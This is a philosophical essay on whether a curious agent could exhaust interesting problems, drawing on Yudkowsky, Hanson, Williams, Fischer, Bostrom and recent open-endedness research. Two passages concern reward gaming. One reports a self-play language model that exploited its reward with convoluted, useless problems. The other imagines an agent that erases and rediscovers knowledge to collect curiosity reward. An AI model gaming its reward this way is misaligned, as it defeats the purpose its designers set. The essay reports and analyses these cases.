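Many unprovable statements may not be worth an agent's attention. The undecidable sentences that Gödel's proof produces are extremely complicated when written out and were designed only to prove the theorem. Feferman says in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics* that many mathematicians think the theorems reveal something fundamental about mathematical knowledge, but that the theorems' importance for mathematics is little understood.

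There are more natural examples, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several besides Goodstein's theorem, including a result about ordering finite trees that needs considerably stronger axioms than those of ordinary arithmetic. Another result is that a certain broad class of sets, all with fairly simple definitions, can be assigned sizes in a consistent way. Mathematicians can prove this only by assuming that some extremely large infinite sets exist.

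Some undecided questions might not have answers to discover. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that there is no infinity between the number of whole numbers and the number of points on a line. ZF can neither prove nor disprove it, and there is no agreement about whether it is true, false or neither. An agent could add the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom and study what followed, but this wouldn't satisfy an agent that wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

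An agent in a finite universe would almost certainly run out of energy or memory before it ran out of mathematics, so it would never reach completion. It could still reach saturation if the remaining theorems came to seem too similar to hold its interest.

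## Whether an agent could keep making problems that are new and interesting

An agent that tired of the theorems within its reach could take up other pursuits. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer, a man who lives as software, has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before taking up woodwork, he contributed new results to group theory, wrote more than 300 comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. A program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts.

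Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. In his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, he objects that Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones. He doubts that some group theory and a few operas could use up everything more interesting than table legs. One of his readers answered that the novel doesn't imply Peer has run out of more interesting problems, because the exoself might have picked table legs after a series of harder subjects. On that reading, Peer learns nothing new while he carves, but he isn't in stasis, since his exoself will soon give him something else to learn.

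### The Fun Space argument

Yudkowsky's own answer relies on Fun Space, the problems that can still teach a given mind something new. The argument has four premises.

1. Learning uses up novelty. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the others almost untouched. The next cube is easier because of this discovery, so it teaches less.
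2. A more intelligent mind uses up novelty faster. It learns more from each problem and sees sooner that other problems are variants of it.
3. A more intelligent mind can also take on problems that used to be impossible for it. A chimpanzee learns nothing from a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand one.
4. A mind that becomes more intelligent gains more problems than it loses.

Yudkowsky concludes that a mind which keeps growing can expect not to run out of interesting problems.

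The first premise fits Schmidhuber's account of compression progress, in which a pattern stops being interesting once the agent has learned it. One reader objected that repetitive work can still bring surprises. On the 89,402nd table leg, Peer might find something crawling in the wood that his theory of table legs didn't predict. He would learn something, but an agent curious about insects could find them much faster by looking for them.

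The third premise has little evidence. Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees and extends the result to minds far beyond ours. He notes that Egan seems to think humans can already understand anything that can be understood. If Egan is right, a larger mind would work faster and remember more, but it might gain few new kinds of insight. Yudkowsky thinks there is no most intelligent possible mind, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

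In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he stated a very strong version of the fourth premise, that Fun Space seems to grow exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he didn't have the mathematics to demonstrate it. By 2008 he was relying on a weaker claim. A mind of size N can represent about 2<sup>N</sup> problems, and he argued that even if only N<sup>2</sup> of them were fun, a mind that stayed the same size could never get through them all.

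Yudkowsky also considers that Fun Space might collapse because there are only so many insights as deep as the ones a first Rubik's Cube provides. A mind that had collected those would move on to shallower ones, until it was left with facts such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. He replies that any list of known insights is finite, so it can't show that there are no more. This is true, but it doesn't show that there are more. He calls his argument from the Busy Beaver function suggestive but not conclusive.

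### How large a mind would have to become

The argument supports endless novelty only for a mind that grows forever, which no mind in a finite universe can do. Lloyd estimates that all the matter and energy in the visible universe could register about 10<sup>90</sup> bits. An agent would have to stop growing before it reached that size, and after that its Fun Space could only shrink as it learned.

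Suppose the agent's memory grows from 10<sup>15</sup> bits, somewhat more than Schmidhuber's estimate implies for a human brain, to 10<sup>90</sup> bits. The number of problems it would have by then depends on how Fun Space grows.

- If Fun Space contains N<sup>2</sup> problems for a mind of N bits, the agent ends up with 10<sup>180</sup>. It can perform only about 10<sup>120</sup> operations, so it terminates with nearly all of them unsolved.
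- If Fun Space contains N problems, the agent has 10<sup>90</sup>. It could spend up to 10<sup>30</sup> operations on each, about a tenth of what all the computers built by 2001 had performed. It could reach saturation if the problems were easier than that.
- If each doubling in size opens up a million new problems, the agent gains about 249 million, because growing from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>90</sup> bits takes 249 doublings. At a hundred problems a day, it would finish them in less than 7,000 years.

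In the last case, a mind has to grow exponentially for its supply of problems to grow steadily. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that this was contrary to our experience as a species. But that experience covers fewer than two doublings in brain size, since a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky expects a growing mind to leave most problems at each level unsolved, like a player who has to move to the next level of a computer game before killing every monster. An agent that could grow no further might return to the problems it had skipped, but by his second premise it would find most of them too easy.

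### Ziesche and Yampolskiy's map of fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to state the question more exactly. They represent each possible mind x and each piece of information y as a string of symbols, and define a function fun(x, y) that is either true or false. It is true if the mind has the ability to turn the information into knowledge and at least one of two further conditions holds:

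- *Novelty fun*: the mind has never turned this information into knowledge before.
- *Process fun*: the mind enjoys the process of doing so, whether or not the information is new to it.

A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual method has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler could have had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, because he already knew Euclid's proof. Someone who looks at a favourite painting again in a different mood may also have process fun. A curious agent would count the new proof as a discovery, but it would learn something from the painting only if it noticed something new.

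Ziesche and Yampolskiy picture an infinite table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. A mind has infinite Fun Space if its row contains "true" infinitely many times. They say they can't prove that any human's row meets this condition, or even that the whole table contains infinitely many "trues". They still expect enhanced humans to have plenty of fun. Even a mind that found every mental process easy could use routine methods to reach new information.

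The problem is that the condition for novelty fun, read literally, makes every new piece of accessible information fun, including every product of two large numbers, although Ziesche and Yampolskiy observe that many new things bore people. Infinity is also the wrong standard for a finite agent, because its row would always contain a finite number of "trues". The standard should be whether the agent would use them up before its energy ran out.

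### Novel and learnable

A definition of open-endedness has to exclude systems that keep producing new things from which an observer learns nothing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended to an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Suppose the system produces a sequence of items, and let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

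- The sequence is *novel* if there is always a less predictable item still to come. For any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- The sequence is *learnable* if seeing more of it always helps. If t′ is later than t but still before T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Their example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could never understand them. An engineering student could be surprised by them and learn from them. A superintelligent alien might immediately understand every design and find none of them new.

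Random noise fails the test. Once an observer of a noisy screen knows the odds of each kind of frame, no future frame is harder to predict than any other, so the screen is no longer novel. If someone keeps changing the channel, and each channel shows noise with different, unrelated odds, every change may bring something new. But the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

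A fixed puzzle generator also fails to keep making problems that are new and interesting. A machine that scrambles Rubik's Cubes at random can produce about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> positions, so an observer who saw one every second would typically go more than 200 years without seeing a repeat. But once the observer knows how the machine scrambles cubes and how to solve them, later cubes are no more surprising than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues argue similarly that if an AI model learns from a fixed data set, an observer who could model the whole data set would eventually find nothing new in the AI's output.

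Even a good source of novelty can fail if the observer's memory is too small. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. When her memory is full, she starts to forget the early ones, so an article on the chain rule in calculus becomes harder to follow because she no longer remembers what a derivative is. An agent with finite memory would eventually have this trouble with any source, unless it could keep compressing what it knew.

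In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) call an environment open-ended only if an agent can keep gaining useful information at a steady rate. They argue that novelty and learnability aren't enough, because an agent might keep learning things that never help it do better. They measure useful information by the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given average reward.

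By this standard, a room with 1,024 slot machines isn't open-ended, because 10 bits are enough to identify which one to play, however complicated the machines are. Even with infinitely many machines whose payoffs are unrelated, the useful information grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of plays.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does qualify. It has infinitely many switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them at each step. Each switch changes the reward by a fixed but unknown amount, and only about 16 percent of them increase it. The agent can therefore always do better by finding another helpful switch. In a finite universe, the environment would have only some number n of switches, which can be set in 2<sup>n</sup> ways, so the agent could never need more than n bits to choose the best setting. A curious agent might still want to know exactly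 how much each switch changes the reward, even after it knew which ones to turn on.

### What open-ended systems have done so far

Researchers have tried for decades to build systems that keep producing novelty. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. *TerraLingua* (2026) attributes this plateau to the simplicity of the systems' worlds, which leave little for later generations to build on.

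In richer simulated worlds, novelty has taken longer to level off. AdA learns to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and its training favours the tasks from which it can learn most. Hughes and colleagues say its novelty begins to level off after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the agent's neural network are both too limited. Another system, POET, evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, and sometimes moves an agent to a different course. Its agents eventually crossed courses that agents trained directly on those courses couldn't. Hughes and colleagues still expect POET's novelty to level off once its agents can cross every kind of terrain the program can generate.

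More recent systems use one language model to invent problems and another to solve them, and in principle the two could improve together forever. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that in long runs the inventor learned to exploit its reward, which depended on how often the solver succeeded. It produced convoluted mathematical statements that didn't help the solver improve. Over 80 percent of them concluded that at least one of several things was true. Stopping the inventor from learning didn't help, because the solver soon exhausted the kinds of problem the inventor could produce.

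Bailey and colleagues then added a third model to judge whether each invented problem was elegant and relevant to a problem the solver hadn't yet solved. With this addition, a solver with 7 billion parameters kept improving for 200 rounds on a set of 3,323 problems. It eventually proved more of them than a model almost a hundred times larger did with four attempts at each. They estimate that the method's eventual success rate is 7 percent higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. But the estimate comes from a curve that is assumed to level off, and the set of target problems is fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the two models could go on finding worthwhile problems indefinitely.

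Other work describes similar failures. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that an earlier system stopped improving or got worse after three rounds, because problems that looked different exercised the same few skills. Its own method kept improving for five rounds, which is still a very short run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites research finding that such systems collapse unless something controls which problems they learn from and ties their rewards to reality. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that had to choose its own goals kept giving itself the same tasks, perhaps because its training had prepared it only to solve single problems set by someone else.

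Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, left groups of three language models to talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or a goal. The models kept using new words, but their messages stayed close in meaning to the ones they started with. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated, their last 500 rounds were on average 0.19 from their first ten. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

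None of the thirteen remedies that Kong and colleagues tried reliably helped. Making one model choose its words much more randomly made its vocabulary 36 times as large, but its range of meanings fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so the added variety was in effect noise. The models weren't learning and received no outside input, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that can do experiments and change its own mind.

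Some researchers are more optimistic. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) presents a system in which models and tasks evolve together "with no predetermined endpoint", but that phrase describes the system's design and doesn't establish how long it can keep producing anything new. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code and build on an archive of earlier versions, but can't change the procedure that decides which versions to explore. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits two other systems with making the self-modification procedure itself editable and calls them "fully open-ended", a term that here also refers to what the systems can change. In *TerraLingua*, agents with limited lifespans left texts that later agents built on in branching lines, somewhat as people build on earlier inventions.

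Some of the plateaus came from badly chosen rewards, which a superintelligent agent could presumably correct. But AdA and POET can each produce only so many kinds of task, and better rewards wouldn't change that. A finite universe would also limit the number of kinds, though the limit may be too high to matter. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, because the number of possible organisms is so large that new ones can be expected to keep appearing.

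### Many combinations, few interesting ones

In almost any medium, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the work. There are 12<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>, melodies of 16 notes that use the twelve notes of an octave. Most listeners would recognise the same melody in a different key, which leaves about 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, but adding a seventeenth note would restore the original number. The agent could therefore never run out of melodies if they can be any length, but it might run out of interesting ones, because most melodies would sound aimless.

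The philosopher Ernest Sosa makes a similar point about truth. Someone who counted the grains in a handful of sand would learn a truth that nobody had known before, but hardly anyone would care what the number was. If the agent is equally indifferent to such facts, an endless supply of them can't prevent saturation.

Whether saturation is possible therefore depends on what makes something interesting. In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the way an observer measures its errors determines which features are worth learning about, so an agent that cared about the exact number of grains of sand in each handful would find a beach very interesting.

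In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom instead distinguishes feeling bored from an activity being boring. Technology might remove the feeling without making the activity any more interesting. On this view, making table legs could be boring even though Peer is never bored. An agent might also reach saturation by mistake, losing interest in problems still worth its attention.

### Whether art would end along with science

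Art might remain a source of new problems even if most discoveries come early, as Hanson predicts. On Econlib in 2010, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether Hanson would also accept that our descendants will have created all interesting art within a million years. He suggested that science might have limits because it aims at truth, while art needn't have any because it depends on creativity. He added that scientific questions, unlike answers, may be as endless as art.

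Hanson answered that our descendants will still find new stories, works of art and even theorems, because there are far too many possible combinations to exhaust. But each new work will be about as valuable as billions of earlier ones that could take its place, so creatures like us will gain little more from it than from the million before it. Creatures that gained ever more value from ever rarer works might be possible, but he doubted they would evolve.

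Hanson's answer leaves more room for curiosity than it first seems to. He asks whether new works will keep making life better at the rate they once did, and he sets aside the value of novelty itself, which is what a curious agent wants. Such an agent could find the billionth great novel as rewarding as the first if it learned something new from it, but curiosity would give it no reason to read a novel whose contents it had already met elsewhere.

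Art may also become harder to make and enjoy. According to a later post on Econlib (2017), almost all art forms become more difficult over time as artists exhaust the easier possibilities, which is possibly why modern music and poetry seem so obscure to outsiders. A superintelligent agent could follow much more difficult art than we can, but this might only delay the problem, because its memory and ability to discern differences would also be finite.

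Art might also give the agent new reasons to return to science. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that mathematicians could keep looking for more beautiful proofs after proving everything provable. An agent could likewise look for a better explanation of a law it already knew.

### Problems made only to be solved

Some people think that inventing problems is pointless even if the supply never ends. One reader of *Complex Novelty* doubted that the universe contained enough natural problems for everyone, and saw no difference between solving another irrelevant mathematical problem and making another table leg. A second reader asked what use it would be to work out the Busy Beaver value for 254 states.

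A curious agent wants to know things whether or not they are useful, so uselessness isn't a good objection to the problems it makes. A reader who designed games for a living said that players enjoy learning new skills even though most games don't put them in any danger. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball into the hole when they could carry it there by hand.

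The objection that invented problems are arbitrary is harder to answer. Yudkowsky accepted in 2002 that an emotional drive to solve puzzles would be arbitrary from a high enough level. He replied that our taste for fat is also arbitrary, and much more repetitive, so his proposal would at least be an improvement. He didn't claim to know whether the arbitrariness could ever be removed.

An agent can make up a problem and still have to discover the solution. For curiosity, whether anyone already knows the answer matters more than who made up the problem. Someone who writes a crossword learns nothing by solving it, but people invented the rules of chess without knowing whether White can always force a win, and nobody knows even now. Conway invented the Game of Life, and other people have been discovering what its patterns do ever since.

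The reader who doubted that there were enough natural problems also worried that minds might one day copy insights directly from one another. Anyone who then solved a problem themselves would have to ignore the option of copying the solution, and the reader feared that the victory wouldn't be real. This worry is partly right if the agent is a civilisation that pools its knowledge. A member who works out a known theorem alone may be curious about it and learn a great deal, but the civilisation discovers nothing unless the member finds a new proof.

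An agent can also exhaust some games. Chess has about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, so an agent with 10<sup>120</sup> operations could probably find the best move in each by working backwards from every checkmate. It couldn't do this for Go, which has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions on a standard board. If it somehow mastered Go, it could play on ever larger boards. Yet a player who understood the standard game might learn few new principles from a board with one more row, just as Yudkowsky doubts that a four-dimensional Rubik's Cube would teach him anything as fundamental as the first one did.

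### Other minds as a source of problems

Unlike a fixed game, an opponent can improve as the player does. In 2002 Yudkowsky proposed increasingly complex social games with many players as one way for a mind to avoid running out of fun. Artists and audiences might also challenge one another, with each new style changing what the audience wants next. Wolpert's theorem gives this idea some support, because two agents whose setups are independent can't both have a guaranteed way of predicting each other.

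But competition doesn't always keep producing new ideas. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied competition in Core War, a game in which short programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model wrote and modified the programs, searching in each round for one that could defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, the programs became better at defeating human-written programs they had never faced.

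Programs from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat and lost to, although their code remained as varied as before. Their behaviour changed less from round to round, partly because each new opponent was a smaller share of the total. Kumar and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continued, the programs would need an exponential number of rounds to converge completely. Such a competition could therefore keep producing small changes for a very long time while offering fewer and fewer new strategies.

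When each program had to defeat only the previous winner, the runs often produced groups of three programs that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. These circles were 77 percent less common when each program had to defeat the winners of up to ten earlier rounds. An agent whose rivals forget earlier rounds might therefore keep facing the same challenges.

Adding rivals also doesn't add resources. If an agent with 10<sup>90</sup> bits of memory split itself into two equal competitors, each would have half as many bits, and the pair would have no more possible states than the original. They might still discover things the original would have missed, because each would force the other to consider moves it wouldn't have chosen. But if they shared everything they learned, they would gradually lose the ability to surprise each other. If they kept secrets, each could go on discovering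 what the other already knew, even after the two together had stopped learning anything new.

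## What a curious mind could do when novelty runs short, and whether a settled future would be a loss

An agent whose discoveries were becoming rare could try to make its curiosity last. It could think more slowly, forget what it knew and rediscover it, divide itself into minds that didn't share answers, or change what it found interesting. Some of these would preserve its curiosity, and others only a similar feeling. The agent might not choose even an option that worked, because it could want answers without wanting to stay curious.

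### Thinking more slowly

Thinking more slowly would spread an agent's thoughts over more years without giving it anything more to be curious about. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, distinguishes objective from subjective time and suggests that digital minds may experience very different amounts of subjective time in a year. Suppose an agent has enough new problems for a thousand years of thought at its present speed. If it thought a thousandth as fast, the problems would last a million years by the clock, but the agent would still experience a thousand years of real curiosity and make the same discoveries.

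Slowing down helps an agent facing termination, which would otherwise run out of energy first, if the agent also cools down as in Dyson's scheme so that each thought uses less energy. An agent facing saturation has no good reason to slow down.

A curious agent has a reason to hurry because other galaxies are disappearing from view. Krauss and Starkman ask what the rush is when billions of years lie ahead, but to an agent that thought a millionth as fast, the roughly two trillion years before those galaxies are gone would feel like only two million. The agent would do better to study the sky at full speed, store the records, and slow down afterwards.

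### Forgetting and finding out again

An agent with a full memory has to forget some things, but it might also forget on purpose. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a proposal to "recycle" desires, in which someone forgets having satisfied a desire and so can satisfy it again.

An agent that has erased a proof from its memory can be genuinely curious about it again. It doesn't know the proof, wants to know it and then learns it, which is all that Haziza's definition requires. But the discovery isn't new over the agent's whole history. An agent that only rediscovers things is repeating itself, like the reader who remembers only the last fifty books.

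An agent that wants answers has no reason to erase what it has learned. Someone who wanted to know who won a game has what she wanted once she knows, and she would lose it if she forgot the result. An agent that wants to be finding things out might choose to forget. Some scientists seem to want both. According to *Goodbye, Einstein*, Reason's review of Horgan's *The End of Science*, many of the people Horgan interviewed wanted to find answers but also to go on asking questions.

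The choice also depends on how a designer measures curiosity. An agent that knows which of 1,024 equally likely laws is true could erase this knowledge, which raises its uncertainty by 10 bits, and then rediscover the law, which lowers it by 10 bits. If its reward counts both changes, the agent gains nothing from the cycle, but if its reward counts only the decreases, it earns 10 bits each time and can repeat the cycle until its energy runs out.

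Forgetting one discovery may not be enough to restore its novelty. An agent that erased Einstein's theory of gravity but kept its measurements and mathematics might work the theory out again in a second. To be puzzled for a century, it would have to erase much of what the theory had helped it learn, and perhaps some of its intelligence.

*In Praise of Boredom* describes Yudkowsky's "small unreasonable fear" that if he ever fully understood the algorithms of intelligence, every new situation would feel like the same thing again. He would then have to choose between eternal boredom and erasing that knowledge, along with all the memories that led to it. The erasure would more or less end his existence as himself. He doesn't expect this to happen, since knowing roughly how learning works hasn't made him tired of learning.

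Erasing memories also raises a problem of consent. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who erases the memory of being in a simulation and then lives in it as a character from *The X-Files*. If the character suffers, it's unclear whether her earlier self's consent still counts, and she might refuse to take her old memories back. An agent that erased its past would likewise create a mind that had never agreed to the plan.

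### Minds that don't share answers

Suppose a million discoveries remain, and the agent divides itself into a thousand equal minds. If they share everything, each needs to make only about a thousand discoveries. Each can make all million if they share nothing, so together they experience a billion discoveries, although the civilisation still learns only a million things.

Human generations already work partly like this. Every child who learns why the moon has phases discovers something new to them, without anyone having to forget it first. A civilisation that kept creating ignorant minds would always have curious members, even if it had long been in stasis as a whole.

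It would be hard to keep the minds from asking one another for answers. If a mind knows that its neighbour has the answer it wants, curiosity alone gives it a reason to ask. It would hold back only if it also wanted to work out the answer itself, as readers of detective novels avoid hearing the ending. The civilisation could hide the existing answers, but it would then be deceiving its members to preserve their curiosity. An agent that wanted only to know things would have no reason to set this up, because it would learn little from watching others discover what it already knew.

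### Changing what it finds interesting

An agent near saturation could make itself care about the many questions it still has. If it became curious about the products of 70-digit numbers, it would run out of energy long before it ran out of multiplications, so it would never reach stasis, which none of the other options can guarantee.

The new curiosity would be genuine if the agent wanted to know each product and didn't know it beforehand. Peer, absorbed in his table legs, may only feel curious, since a program makes him enjoy the work whether or not it teaches him anything. Yudkowsky draws a similar line. He thinks a mind may reasonably exempt its own lowest-level calculations from boredom, just as people don't get bored with breathing. But he thinks someone who rearranges her emotions so that she is desperate to rescue a character she knows is a puppet may cross from "emotional reengineering"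 into "self-delusion".

An agent that cared about deep laws would have little reason to make itself love multiplication instead, because by its present standards the altered agent's future would be trivial. It would choose the change only if it wanted to be curious about something, no matter what. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison between civilisations with different standards of novelty. Aliens who saw a video game as new whenever its pixels changed shade would bore us, while aliens with stricter standards than ours might lose interest in humanity after watching one person for one day.

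### Williams's dilemma

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that an endless life would be undesirable whether one's interests stayed the same or changed. His example is a woman in a play by Karel Čapek. When she was 42, her father gave her an elixir that stopped her ageing. At 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

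Williams thinks an endless life is worth wanting for a person only if she would really be the one living it and it would suit the aims she has now. Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of his 1994 essay, explains the dilemma that follows. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone like her and matter to her will eventually have happened, and she will become bored. If her character changes, it's unclear why she should now want a life built around aims she doesn't have.

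Williams calls a desire categorical if it gives someone a reason to go on living. The desire for food usually isn't categorical, because people want food on the assumption that they will still be alive. In the think tank IEET's restatement of his argument, an immortal would exhaust her categorical desires and become apathetic. A desire to discover how the universe works might be an exception, and 1000-Word Philosophy says it is hard to imagine a scientist ever exhausting it. But a human scientist has only a few decades, and an agent that lasted far longer might still exhaust it.

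Williams also considers an eternity of intense intellectual inquiry. He objects that someone who loses herself completely in such work may no longer be the person who hoped to live forever. Fischer replies that absorbing work turns a person's attention away from herself, but the experience is still hers.

### Fischer's repeatable pleasures

Fischer thinks Williams asks too much of an endless life. An endless life could include many activities, and it needn't be absorbing at every moment, since a mortal life with long periods of boredom can be well worth living.

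Fischer also distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney only to prove that she can overcome her fear of heights may be delighted and never want to climb it again. But people can enjoy good food and music many times. Fischer tells the story of André, who loved goose liver and found a superb one in a small town in the Swiss Alps. He stayed three extra days and ordered it every evening. Fischer's own favourite is Bach's second partita for solo violin, and he sees no reason he would ever tire of it in a life that also contained other things.

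A discovery is more like climbing Mount Whitney than hearing the partita, because nobody who remembers a discovery can make it again. Repeatable pleasures might therefore keep an endless life worth living without keeping anyone curious. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* used the same partita to ask whether a musician loses interest in a piece once he can analyze it completely. He might stay interested, but he would be enjoying something he already understood.

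Fischer answers the other half of the dilemma by looking at how a person's character changes. Someone who loves Manhattan now can expect to prefer warmth and quiet in old age without thinking she would be better off dead. She can value that later life if her preferences change because she has reflected on her experience, but she may not if someone brainwashes her. By this test, an agent that came to love railway timetables by studying them could regard the change as its own. An agent that rewrote its interests overnight is a harder case, because it chose the change but not as a result of any experience with timetables.

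Later writers disagree. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, describes the state Williams feared as indifference to the world and to ourselves, and reports that most critics reject Williams's arguments. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker conclusion, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. An agent that could inspect and edit its own motives might be able to check whether it had those features, or give them to itself.

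According to IEET, Samuel Scheffler objects that Williams's examples aren't really about immortality. EM's case seems to support him, since 342 years were enough to bore her. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) argues that neither side has firm grounds for its claims and suggests that the debate may still lack coherent concepts.

### Which steps hold for any mind

Whether repetition causes boredom depends on psychology. Fischer remarks that Williams must mean creatures like us, because otherwise his argument would imply that an eternal God is bored. Yudkowsky argues that evolution happened to make humans want novelty for its own sake and that other minds needn't share this desire. A machine that wanted only paperclips would keep using the best method it knew without getting bored. Humans vary too. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning the same way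 year after year, and another that some enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times.

Other steps in the exhaustion argument don't depend on how a mind feels. If its premises are true, an agent with fixed interests runs out of discoveries even if it has never been bored. It would have no unanswered questions it cared about, and it might not mind having none.

Williams's worry about a changing character rests partly on the special concern people have for their own futures. A civilisation of machines might not care whether its successors counted as the same minds, but it could still care whether they would pursue the questions that interest it now. If it expected its interests to drift, it would have a reason to slow the drift, or at least to answer the questions it cared about most before it lost interest in them.

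### A prison or a golden age

Krauss and Starkman write that for minds that could only relive old thoughts, eternity would be "a prison, rather than an endlessly receding horizon of creativity and exploration". The comparison suggests a mind that wants to get out. But an agent in an exact loop has the same memories each time it reaches a given point, so it can't remember earlier passes. An agent in saturation may have nothing left it wants to find out. Horgan's godlike computer would be much more like a prisoner, because it is still asking why anything exists.

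Anyone who objects to stasis therefore has to argue that a life without discovery is worse even if the one living it is content. Yudkowsky thinks it is worse. He imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever, and he would count most of their future as lost. But he also says that this judgment rests on a human value, and the aliens would have no obvious reason to accept it.

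Stent expected people to settle into leisure once progress ended. Dickerson and Delbruck report that he compared this "Golden Age" to an idealised picture of Polynesia, with no toil or grief, much "synthetic happiness", and a sense of oneness with the universe. He believed progress would bring this about by making people more secure. In his view, adults get their drive to control the world from insecurity in childhood, so each increase in security would weaken the drive in the next generation. A few ambitious people would keep the economy running for everyone else.

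Dickerson says that Stent viewed this future with great regret and used its name ironically. Horgan expects a similar future after the end of science. Reason describes his version as "a bored hedonism", perhaps interrupted by wars.

Dickerson answers that people have been freed from want once before, when they invented farming. A few early farmers may have spent their spare time idle, but the surplus also supported artisans, who laid the basis for technology and cities. He adds that natural selection favoured curious groups, so curiosity doesn't depend only on hardship. This is good evidence against Stent's claim that comfort destroys curiosity, but weaker evidence about a civilisation that has run out of discoveries, because early farmers still had many left to make. Stent's account of childhood may not apply to an artificial agent, since its designers could make it curious without making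 it insecure.

Aristotle offers a more positive view of life after discovery. Fischer describes Aristotle's distinction between activities that are complete in themselves, such as enjoying myself, and processes that aim at a result, such as learning a theorem. I have enjoyed myself as soon as I am doing so, but I have not learned the theorem until the learning is over. Contemplating a theorem I understand is complete at every moment, so it can continue when there is nothing left to prove. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that those who know can be expected to spend their time more pleasantly than those who inquire. On this view, an agent in completion would have reached the condition that made inquiry worthwhile.

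Friendship and love may also keep their value without producing anything new. Two friends who have told each other everything can still want to spend the evening together.

### Whether a repeated experience adds anything

If the agent's experiences begin to repeat, the value of its future depends partly on whether having exactly the same experience again adds anything. Bostrom (2006) discusses this in *Quantity of experience* by supposing that two brains are in identical conscious states. *Duplication* is the view that there are two experiences, exactly alike, and *Unification* is the view that there is only one.

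Bostrom defends Duplication with three main arguments.

- Unification would make it harmless, at least as far as pain is concerned, to copy a brain in agony. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause any additional pain. He thinks we should reject a view with this result.
- In such a universe, a few observers will measure the temperature of the background radiation wrongly and read 3.1 kelvin when it is 2.7. Our own reading is evidence because far more observers get the right result than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones.
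- Unification makes a person's consciousness depend on distant or long-dead brains. Someone might become conscious at 10:32 one evening, when her brain first entered a state that had never existed before, and lose consciousness two minutes later when it entered a sequence that had.

Zuboff is the only published defender of Unification that Bostrom found. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon exchanges their parts piece by piece until each brain's matter is where the other's was. Zuboff argues that no single exchange moves a person who started at one end, so that person must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain we say is at which end.

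The third argument shows that the dispute covers repetitions in time as well as copies in space. Suppose an agent relives the same thousand years 10<sup>47</sup> times, filling a future of 10<sup>50</sup> years. On Unification, it has only a thousand years of experience in all, whereas on Duplication it has the full 10<sup>50</sup>.

How much the extra experience from repetition is worth depends on what one values. It would be odd to say that a repeated agony is bad every time but a repeated joy is good only once, so someone who values pleasant experience has a reason to value every repetition. Someone who values knowledge might still say that repeating a thousand years of learning adds no discoveries, even though the agent feels the pleasure of discovery again.

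### When discovery ends

How much this matters depends on when new discoveries stop. Suppose a civilisation lasts 10<sup>50</sup> years, as its energy might allow, and its knowledge plateaus after a million years, as Hanson's argument suggests it might. Discovery would then take up one part in 10<sup>44</sup> of its history, and nearly all of its future would be settled.

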